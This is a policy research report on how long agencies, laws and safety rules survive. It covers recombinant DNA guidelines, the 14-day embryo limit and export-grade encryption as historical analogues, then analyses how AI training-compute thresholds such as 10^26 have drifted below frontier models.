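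*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that Kaufman compared two dates half a century apart, so an agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appeared in neither list. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments and left out independent agencies. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to follow every agency created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory bodies and a few other types. Of 426 agencies, 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. Lewis's article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, which The Wilson Quarterly reports in *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

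Dividing the 251 deaths by the roughly 6,500 years that these agencies lived gives a death rate of about 3.9% a year. The equivalent rate for Kaufman's agencies is about 0.3%. Much of the supposed immortality of agencies therefore came from the choice of sample. But the two men also studied agencies founded in different periods, and a department that has lasted since the nineteenth century is bound to be more durable than the average new one.

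Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies created under the New Deal in Roosevelt's first term. Sixteen of them, or 25%, still existed in 2007. Thirty per cent lasted five years or less and 54% lasted twelve or less, which implies that around 6% ended each year over the first twelve years. Few ended between the ages of twelve and fifty, and of the 20 that reached fifty, only four had ended by 2007, a rate of about 1% a year.

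A closure rate that falls with age doesn't necessarily show that each year of survival makes an agency safer, because the most fragile agencies may simply close first. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) offer a different reason why risk need not fall steadily with age. Closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be sure. A new agency may therefore face a lower risk of closure at first and a higher risk later.

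Lewis found that politics predicts the termination of agencies better than size does. An agency's risk of termination in any given year was 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who held office when the agency was created. The risk about doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, and more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. An agency created under one party's complete control and operating under the other's was about 25% less likely to survive thirty years. Lewis measured size by whether an agency had its own line in the budget, and this made no clear difference.

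Agencies that Congress created by statute were also about half as likely to end in a given year as those that presidents or departments created by order. Among the New Deal bodies, those created by statute lasted an average of 37 years up to 2007, compared with 23 for the rest. The eight created by order averaged eight and a half years, but that group is small, and officials intended many New Deal bodies to deal with a temporary emergency.

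The New Deal figures also show that political allies, not only enemies, close agencies. Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that died, and Reagan, who had promised to shrink the bureaucracy, closed none. Allies can close an agency because it has finished its work or because they want to tidy up the bureaucracy.

In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers were no more likely to close an executive agency that missed its targets than one that met them. They preferred to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially ones in the news, and the replacements performed no better. Among 142 independent American federal agencies, those that proactively adapted to changing circumstances faced a higher risk of termination, although staying the same did not clearly lower the risk.

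### Dead agencies and living functions

An agency's death often changes less than the term suggests, because Lewis counts an agency as dead if its name, location and functions have all changed, even if its staff and some of its duties continue elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the National Biological Service, most of its people and work moved to the United States Geological Survey. In this report's terms, the form ended but much of the effect persisted. By contrast, when Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995, most of its functions ended too.

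Agencies can also outlive their purpose. In the 1920s the federal government set up a helium reserve to supply its airships. According to Boin and colleagues, Congress did not move to eliminate the reserve until 1995, decades after the navy had stopped flying airships. The Bureau of Mines began as a safety agency and lasted 22 years after a rival agency took over mine inspections, and closing it then took three months.

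The best count of bodies that exist but do little covers international organisations. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), sorted international economic organisations by whether they were still making progress on their mandates. About 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still had offices or held meetings but achieved little. Counting only whether the organisations existed would give a survival rate of 90%. Gray found that organisations did better when they could attract talented people and gave their staff some autonomy. Her categories require judgment about what counts as progress, but the gap between existing and working would be large even if she misjudged many cases.

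Records that go back far enough also show many organisations ending outright. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), counted intergovernmental organisations from 1815 onwards and found that more than a third had ended. Shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause. Organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most likely to end.

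### Persistence that may be noise

Other researchers make much bolder claims about how long the effects of the past last. For instance, economists have reported that African regions that lost more people to the slave trade have lower levels of trust today. Such studies usually compare a historical characteristic with a modern outcome across hundreds of places and find a strong correlation.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economic historian Morgan Kelly argued that many of these correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, such as climate and wealth, so 500 districts might provide only as much independent information as a few dozen unrelated ones. Standard tests that treat each district as a separate observation will find patterns in pure chance. Kelly showed this by generating maps of random noise in which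 nearby points had similar values. In most of the more than two dozen published studies he examined, such noise often explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable did. Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley later extended the work and remained sceptical.

Their criticism applies to some of the studies described above more than others, and it does not show that history has no lasting effects. It bears most directly on the claim, which Pierson takes from the economic historian Douglass North, that early institutions explain why some countries are still rich and others poor, because much of the later statistical support for that claim compares places in this way. It has little bearing on counts of agencies that ended, which don't compare places. Freitas-Groff compares measures on either side of a voting threshold, and his method doesn't require distant places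 to be independent of each other as the studies Kelly criticizes do. His results are not wholly independent, though, since states copy their neighbours. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) studied 602 state policies over seven decades and found that proximity best predicted how they spread between 1950 and 2000. Such copying would make Freitas-Groff's margin of error too narrow, but is unlikely to create a gap of 40 points.

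Lewis's findings about political turnover have a similar weakness, but across time rather than across places. His data cover thousands of agency-years but only six occasions on which the presidency changed parties, and other events in those years affected many agencies at once. The overall death rate is solid, but the 67% increase under an unfriendly president is less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

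### Base rates for an AI law or agency

| What researchers followed | Share surviving | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly passed a referendum (Freitas-Groff) | Just under 80% | 100 years |
| Federal agencies existing in 1923 (Kaufman) | 85% | 50 years |
| Federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 (Lewis) | 41% | Up to 51 years |
| New Deal bodies (Boin and colleagues) | 25% | 71 to 74 years |
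| Intergovernmental organisations since 1815 (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | Under two-thirds | Up to two centuries |

Laws seem to last much longer than the agencies that carry them out. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI would expect a law passed this year to remain on the books for decades, but would give a new agency roughly an 18% to 30% chance of ceasing to exist within five years. The lower figure is Lewis's average rate, and the higher comes from the New Deal record. The estimate should be lower for an agency with its own statute and higher for one based on an executive order, because the next president can withdraw the order in a day, as President Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI.

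There are no comparable statistics for safety rules that companies write for themselves. Publicly traded North American companies have a half-life of about ten years, which limits how long a policy can last if it depends on the company staying in business. A company can also drop a policy long before the company disappears.

Two features of AI laws suggest that they will be less durable than average. They attract a lot of attention, and passage had a weaker long-run effect on salient policies. Many also depend on a number, such as a compute threshold, that legislators can raise or lower like a tax rate. Polarisation could make them less durable still. DellaVigna and Kim found that since 1990 a state's political leaning has predicted whether it introduces partisan laws, and most of the century covered by Freitas-Groff's estimates came before 1990. If AI regulation became a partisan cause,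 opponents would have more reason to remember it. In the same record, nearly 40% of narrowly defeated measures were in place a century later, which offers some encouragement to people whose bills fail.

The speed of AI progress raises a more basic doubt about applying these rates to AI rules. Most state referendums concern subjects that change slowly, and a property tax from the 1920s can still be collected today. Freitas-Groff has suggested that a policy's effect may depend more on whether technology makes it obsolete than on whether politicians repeal it, but his 80% figure doesn't measure how soon policies become obsolete. The helium reserve shows that a government may take decades to act once a policy is obsolete. In that time, several generations of AI systems could appear that a rule's drafters never considered.

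A survival rate also averages over policies that were mostly challenged separately, in different states and different years, whereas AI rules would be challenged together. If a much stronger system appeared, it would test every threshold, evaluation standard and licensing scheme within the same few months. A long-run average survival rate of 80% would be compatible with nearly all of them holding or nearly all of them failing.

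The mechanism that makes state laws last may not work for AI laws either. According to Freitas-Groff, a law is safe once people stop thinking about it. That requires a quiet period after the vote, but developers now release new models every few weeks, and each release gives somebody a reason to reopen the argument.

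## Earlier safety rules that met stronger technology

Survival rates for ordinary laws have mostly been measured on laws about subjects that change slowly. A closer comparison for AI is a safety rule written for one level of technical ability that people later had to apply at a higher one. Three well-documented examples are the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, and the American limits on exporting strong encryption. The DNA guidelines were conditions attached to research grants, the embryo limit became criminal law in several countries, and the encryption limits were built into software that stayed in use for years after the government dropped them.

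### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different species. For example, a researcher can cut open a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, insert a frog gene, and put the loop back, and the bacterium then copies the frog gene every time it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972, and some of them soon worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease, perhaps cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that university and industrial laboratories all observed the pause.

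About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended restarting most of the work behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk and asked scientists to keep deferring a few, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. It described these assignments as interim, with protection strictest at the start, and acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious than feared.

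The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes their two scales of containment. The physical scale ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The biological scale, from EK1 to EK3, concerned the bacteria themselves. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to alter the strain so it would die outside the laboratory, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight. The guidelines set a level on both scales for each kind of experiment and prohibited some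 experiments outright.

NIH had little evidence on which to base its guidelines for recombinant DNA research. In a draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), the agency conceded that its confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on the judgment of scientists.

The NIH could act without Congress because it attached its rules on recombinant DNA research to its grants. Other federal agencies adopted the rules, but private companies could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, some of which would have covered industry, but none reached the floor of either house. A few towns and states passed their own rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than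 75 hours of testimony. The panel then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

### From a frozen rule to quarterly revision

The NIH guidelines were hard to change at first, although guidance is supposed to be easier to change than law. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, recalls thinking that they clearly needed revision within six months (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). By his account, the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had set out no procedure for making them. It had avoided the formal procedures of regulatory agencies so that it could keep up with new findings. Opponents of the research then concentrated on how NIH changed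 and administered the rules, and the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

The December 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also created a procedure for amending the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which would debate it in public and vote. An NIH official would then make the final decision. From then on, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months.

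Nearly all the major amendments loosened the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists them. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. In November it lowered the requirements for other host cells, and in July 1981, five years after issuing the guidelines, it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

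Researchers had strong reasons to want the rules relaxed. A P4 laboratory needed special engineering, and Fredrickson recalls that scientists particularly disliked having to get NIH's approval before changing anything in a project. Many of the people who judged the risk to be small were also burdened by the rules, which is a reason to scrutinize the relaxation, but the evidence supports it fairly well. Participants at a 1977 workshop that brought in specialists on infection agreed that recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. After ten years and millions of experimental clones, Talbot, himself an NIH official, reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

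The guidelines were loosened but not abolished. In April 1981 the scientists David Baltimore and Allen Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then the remaining rules were much less burdensome, which probably made them easier to retain.

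### The committees that stayed

Under the 1976 guidelines, each university's institutional biosafety committee helped oversee the work. Since the 1978 revision, at least two members of each committee have had to come from outside the institution. The committees have outlasted most of the rules they first applied. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards that affect human health. The draft would keep the committees, with at least two outside members, and give them a wider range of research to review. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), a single member could approve some low-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the present rules forbid. Compliance would still be a condition of funding. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy in the fall.

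The central committee stopped reviewing individual trials of human gene transfer in 2019, when NIH renamed it and broadened its subject. According to NIH, the committee had publicly reviewed only about 20% of such trials, and only 1% qualified after the agency narrowed the criteria in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration and the local committees were already reviewing the same trials.

The practice of matching precautions to risk has outlasted the containment levels of 1976, as have the local committees that carry it out. It is harder to judge whether these committees prevent accidents, because they can meet and approve projects for decades without anyone checking. The 2026 draft would make this easier to find out by requiring institutions to post committee minutes and incident reports online.

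The voluntary pause of 1974 also set a precedent that a more powerful technique later tested. CRISPR-Cas9, a precise gene-editing tool, made it possible to alter human embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. Scientists called for a moratorium until they could agree on how to do this safely and ethically. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies from edited embryos. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. The scientist had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison. Colleagues again called for a global moratorium, but many leading scientists opposed it. The 1974 pause is weak evidence that scientists would hold to an open-ended one, because it lasted only seven months before Asilomar and everyone involved expected a meeting to settle when it would end.

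### The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

About 15 days after fertilisation, a human embryo forms the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis. Until roughly that point the embryo can still split into twins, so some philosophers and theologians argue that it is not yet an individual. In 1979 a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. The Act makes it a crime to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days (not counting time in a freezer), whichever comes first.

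The 14-day limit was a compromise between people who wanted to ban all research on embryos and people who saw no reason to stop at two weeks. Nothing in biology makes the fourteenth day a sharp boundary, but Warnock defended a limit in days because anyone could check it by counting. About a dozen countries eventually put the limit into law, and others, including China, adopted it as guidance. The United States has no federal law setting a limit, although since the 1990s Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Privately funded American scientists followed professional guidelines.

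For decades the limit did not prevent any experiment that would otherwise have worked, because researchers could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. Embryos in a dish usually died about a week after fertilisation, around the age when an embryo normally implants in the womb. A few survived for about nine days.

In 2016 Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's team at Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou's team at Rockefeller University in New York published a way round this obstacle. They let embryos attach to the bottom of a dish in a suitable growth medium and kept them developing for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped because of the 14-day limit, even though no federal law required the New York team to follow it. It isn't certain how much longer those embryos would have lived, but in 2019 Chinese laboratories kept monkey embryos alive for up to 20 days, which suggests that the rule was replacing technical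 difficulty as the main obstacle. Complying now meant giving up a chance to study the third and fourth weeks, when the body plan takes shape and from which researchers have very little human material.

The first change was to the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which many laboratories and funders follow. The 2016 edition prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days. In 2021 the society removed this prohibition without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country, and advised that a specialised review could consider longer experiments case by case where the public broadly supported them and local law allowed them.

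This did not change national laws. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in November 2024. Only parliaments can change the limit, and at the end of 2024 it was still 14 days in both countries, as it was in Australia, Canada and Sweden. Germany forbids research on embryos altogether.

The Act of 1990 has started to drift in marginal cases. Researchers can now grow structures that closely resemble embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described one that looked much like a human embryo at 14 days. British law was not written with such models in mind and its 14-day limit does not cover them, so British scientists drew up a voluntary code in 2024, an example of layering. In Australia, where the law defines an embryo more broadly, the licensing committee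 decided in 2021 that a model made at Monash University counted as an embryo.

The limit was useful even while no laboratory could reach it. It settled a political dispute and gave scientists legal protection for experiments on younger embryos, which was much of what Warnock's committee wanted. But the 26 years from the British Act to the experiments of 2016 provide almost no evidence about whether scientists would obey the limit once it became inconvenient. Only the roughly ten years since then do, and that evidence is mixed. The two teams stopped in time, but the main professional body withdrew its prohibition within five years.

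### Weak keys for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Vermeer writes that it was almost entirely a government concern in the United States until the 1970s. Then businesses began to need it for computer networks, and academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. In 1979 it began to talk openly with academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited national security review of research.

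That agreement broke down as banking and shopping moved online. The government classified encryption as a munition, and companies needed its approval to export products above a certain strength. They could get approval by using key escrow, which meant keeping a spare key for authorised requests. This security rule was meant to protect the government's ability to read other people's messages, and it did so by making products less secure.

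In the 1990s the usual limit for exported software was a 40-bit key. There are 2⁴⁰ such keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The computers of the time were much slower, but in August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. Public keys, which work differently and have to be longer, had an export limit of 512 bits.

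A web browser in Paris had to connect to a server in Chicago, so the two programs started each connection by comparing the encryption methods they supported and choosing one. To serve foreign customers under the government's export policy, engineers included weak "export-grade" methods in the shared standard and in the software on both sides.

Compliance was expensive, and the government did not bear most of the cost. Vermeer cites evidence that American companies lost customers to foreign competitors with no such limits, and that the rules slowed the spread of good encryption at home. He thinks they very probably limited its spread abroad too, but determined users could still get it, including those who worried the NSA most. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harms. Bills in Congress and free-speech lawsuits increased the pressure,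 and in January 2000 the government let companies export strong mass-market encryption products after a one-time review. The executive branch had imposed the limits by regulation and could remove most of them the same way.

### FREAK and Logjam

Nobody had to remove the weak methods from the software, and many people didn't. An operator who switched them off might lose a few visitors with very old browsers, while leaving them on caused no visible problems because modern browsers normally used stronger ones.

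In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, a French institute, and Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key, and the server sent back a 512-bit public key. The browser should have rejected this key because it had requested a stronger one, but a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker then had to break the key by factoring it, which means splitting a large number into the two primes that make it up. The first public factoring of a 512-bit key, in 1999, took an international team months. By 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key for long periods, so breaking one key could open many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still offered these keys, and the researchers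 demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

Two months later, researchers from several universities and institutes published a related attack, Logjam, on another way of agreeing a key. This time the fault was in the standard, which had the server sign its part of the exchange but not the choice of method, so the browser couldn't tell that an attacker had swapped a strong method for an export-grade one. Most servers that allowed the weak method relied on one of a few 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of calculation on one of those primes, the researchers needed a minute or two to break an individual connection that used it. About 8% of the million most popular secure websites were vulnerable.

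The weak methods had outlasted the policy by 15 years. They became more dangerous over that period because almost anyone with a credit card could now buy computing power that only governments and large teams once had. Some leftovers lasted even longer. Vermeer reports that allowing export-grade encryption contributed to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries.

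The old standard was easy to abandon. Once the two attacks became public, browser makers began to release fixes within weeks, and few users noticed any loss. Arthur's model of lock-in, in which an outdated standard can survive because its users need one another, may describe the first few years after 2000, when many people abroad still ran old browsers. Neglect explains the later years better. Freitas-Groff found something similar for state laws, which often seem to last because people forget about them.

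### Law, guidance and code as carriers of a rule

| | DNA guidelines | 14-day limit | Export-grade encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule stood | Guidance, as a condition of NIH funding | Law in about a dozen countries, guidance in others | Export regulations, then software |
| Who could change it | NIH, after public comment | Parliaments for the laws, professional bodies for the guidance | The executive branch for the regulations, each software maker and server operator for the code |
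| Cost of compliance | High at first, then falling | Almost none until about 2016 | High for software firms until 2000 |
| First serious strain | Within six months | 26 years after the British Act | Within a few years, as online trade grew |
| Form today | Still in force, much looser, with a replacement in draft | Laws largely intact, main international guidance looser | Most limits ended in 2000, weak code remained in 2015 |
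| Effect | Precautions still depend on estimated risk | Researchers have stopped in time, but embryo models escape some laws | Did not keep strong encryption from determined users, and left others exposed |

The history of the DNA guidelines suggests that guidance adapts quickly only if somebody has the authority and a procedure to change it. NIH took two and a half years to make its first revision and about three months for each later one. The society that changed the embryo guidelines did not need a parliament to do so, but it also has no power to punish a laboratory that ignores them. NIH could withhold funding, which gave its guidance some of the force of law while leaving the details to officials.

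A statute is harder to weaken on impulse. Even if most embryologists came to favour a 28-day limit tomorrow, British researchers would still have to stop at 14 days. The same rigidity makes a statute slow to adapt when researchers develop something its definitions don't cover, as they did with embryo models. A limit on days shares this weakness with an AI compute threshold, because both are easy to check but measure only a proxy for what people care about.

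Unlike guidelines and laws, code keeps operating without anyone choosing to comply. A researcher who thinks a guideline is obsolete can campaign against it, and police can't enforce a repealed law. But a server with an export-grade option will keep offering it until its operator changes the settings or replaces the software. After the US government repealed the policy, software still produced weak keys, which now benefited anyone who could intercept a connection.

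If engineers build a good safeguard into widely used software, it may also keep working after a government loses interest in it. But like the weak keys, it would last because nobody looks at it. The first person with a motive to remove it might find that easy, especially if they control the machine it runs on.

The burden of complying with a rule may explain whether it changed as much as its carrier does, meaning whether it stood in law, guidance or code. Biologists and software companies were heavily burdened by their rules, had influence with the people who could change them, and got them loosened. The embryo limit burdens only a small number of laboratories, which may be why parliaments have not hurried to reconsider it. After 2000, nobody noticed any burden from the weak keys, so few people bothered to delete them. This explanation fits all three histories without giving much weight to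 the carrier. The cases cannot separate the two explanations, because the carrier, the subject and the distribution of burdens all changed together from one case to the next.

### How much three cases can support

Like the QWERTY keyboard, these cases are famous because they make instructive stories, so they are a poor sample of safety rules. Even three randomly chosen cases would be weak evidence of how often rules survive a leap in technology. If all three survived, the true survival rate could still be as low as about 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, and the three rules discussed here did not all have the same outcome.

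The cases are better for ruling out general claims, since one counterexample can refute the idea that guidance always adapts faster than law, or that repealing a policy ends its effects. They also suggest that a forecaster should check whether any developer has found an AI rule burdensome, because if none has, the rule's survival so far is weak evidence that it will last. For a rule in guidance, the forecaster should also check whether a revision procedure already exists, and for a rule in code, whether anyone is responsible for removing it when it becomes harmful.

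Vermeer also compares AI with nuclear technology and the internet, and concludes that no earlier technology is a perfect match. He observes that governments control physical things much more successfully than information. An inspector can visit a P4 laboratory or an incubator full of embryos, but encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and so is an AI model once its weights are public. The encryption case is therefore probably the closest guide to rules that try to contain published models, while the DNA case may be a better guide to rules for the few companies that can afford to train the largest models.

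AI may also advance faster than the technologies in these histories did. NIH took 30 months to make the first revision to its own guidance, on a subject its scientists understood well. A regulator that took as long to revise an AI rule issued today would finish in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well have surpassed the best human experts before then.

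## Technical standards for AI since 2023

Legislators who want to impose extra duties for the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them. They have favoured training compute because, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*, it is easy to count and hard to fake. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, whereas its abilities become clear only afterwards. American lawmakers chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is still in use, although the order that introduced it is no longer in force, but it now misses many of the leading models.

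### A figure that outlived its order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then supposed to update regularly. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time, and GPT-4 had probably used about a fifth of that.

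President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule four months earlier but had not finished it, and the department never changed the figure. In September 2025 California used 10²⁶ in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act, which took its present form in March 2026, uses the same number. Both laws also have a revenue test, so the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU had chosen 10²⁵ in its AI Act of 2024.

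The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the executive order that set it. A legislature that copies an existing figure avoids an argument about where to draw the line, and a developer that already measures its training compute for California can use the same count for New York. This is a small case of increasing returns, though the states may simply have had no better number.

| Text | Figure | Who can change it |
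|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | The Secretary of Commerce, as needed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The legislature, on yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | The legislature, by amending the statute |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object |

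The American text whose threshold could be updated most quickly was also the easiest to abolish. California's law is slower to update and harder to abolish. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. The EU's arrangement falls between the two. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. In October 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

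Crossing the European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. An outdated threshold therefore leaves a smaller gap in Europe than in California, if officials notice the models they should designate.

### How far the threshold has drifted

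Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Over three years, that comes to

6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10²³.

At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match a late-2023 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while using less than 1/200 of the threshold compute. Matching a late-2023 model trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than the 10²³ at which a model starts to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines.

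If efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets only a little over 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). A legislature that cut its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ today would restore the coverage that 10²⁶ gave in about September 2025, when California adopted it.

Other estimates of the rate are much lower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Training became 12 times more efficient through better data and 3.7 times more efficient through better model designs. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would now achieve what took 10²⁶ in 2023, so a threshold set that year would be almost seven times too high. But their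 runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and they left out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from that stage, so the sixfold figure is probably the better guide for a law.

All this assumes that the threshold should catch a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become harmless because stronger models exist, although defences against it may improve. On this view, the figure should fall every year. But a legislature may instead want to cover the most advanced models because their risks are the least understood, in which case the figure should rise as the largest training runs grow. The EU and California both describe their target partly in terms of the frontier. A law with both aims has no single correct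 number, which makes it harder to agree on an update.

### Leading models below the line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released this year had used less than 10²⁶ of compute, including some that advanced the frontier. Until then, outsiders could suppose that developers were spending enough extra compute to keep their best models above that threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so California's method of counting would not put these models above 10²⁶ either.

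Vladimir Nesov, another participant in that discussion, pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. If they did, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California, but the duties for each new frontier model don't apply to most of the models it released this year. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He also expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

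Better methods let Anthropic reach the frontier with most of its 2026 models without crossing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For those models, it never had to decide whether to stop, as embryologists did when they reached their 14-day limit. Nobody broke or evaded the rule. This is a clear case of drift, and the evidence for it no longer depends on estimates of how fast methods improve.

The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence, would let researchers publish algorithmic advances while governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worried that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be nearly large enough to exploit these advances. A third participant drew the milder conclusion that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed and a pause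 would have to be shorter. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which the disclosure does not show.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). When Anthropic supported California's law, it called 10²⁶ a starting point, but it has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

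McCandlish argues for a threshold of 10²⁵ on the grounds that the higher one misses capable models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, leads the opposition. He described 10²⁵ as about one hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. At that threshold, rules for advanced systems would also apply to developers of much weaker ones. The costs would burden small firms most, since a large company can spread the expense of lawyers and evaluations over far more revenue. In October he had warned that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

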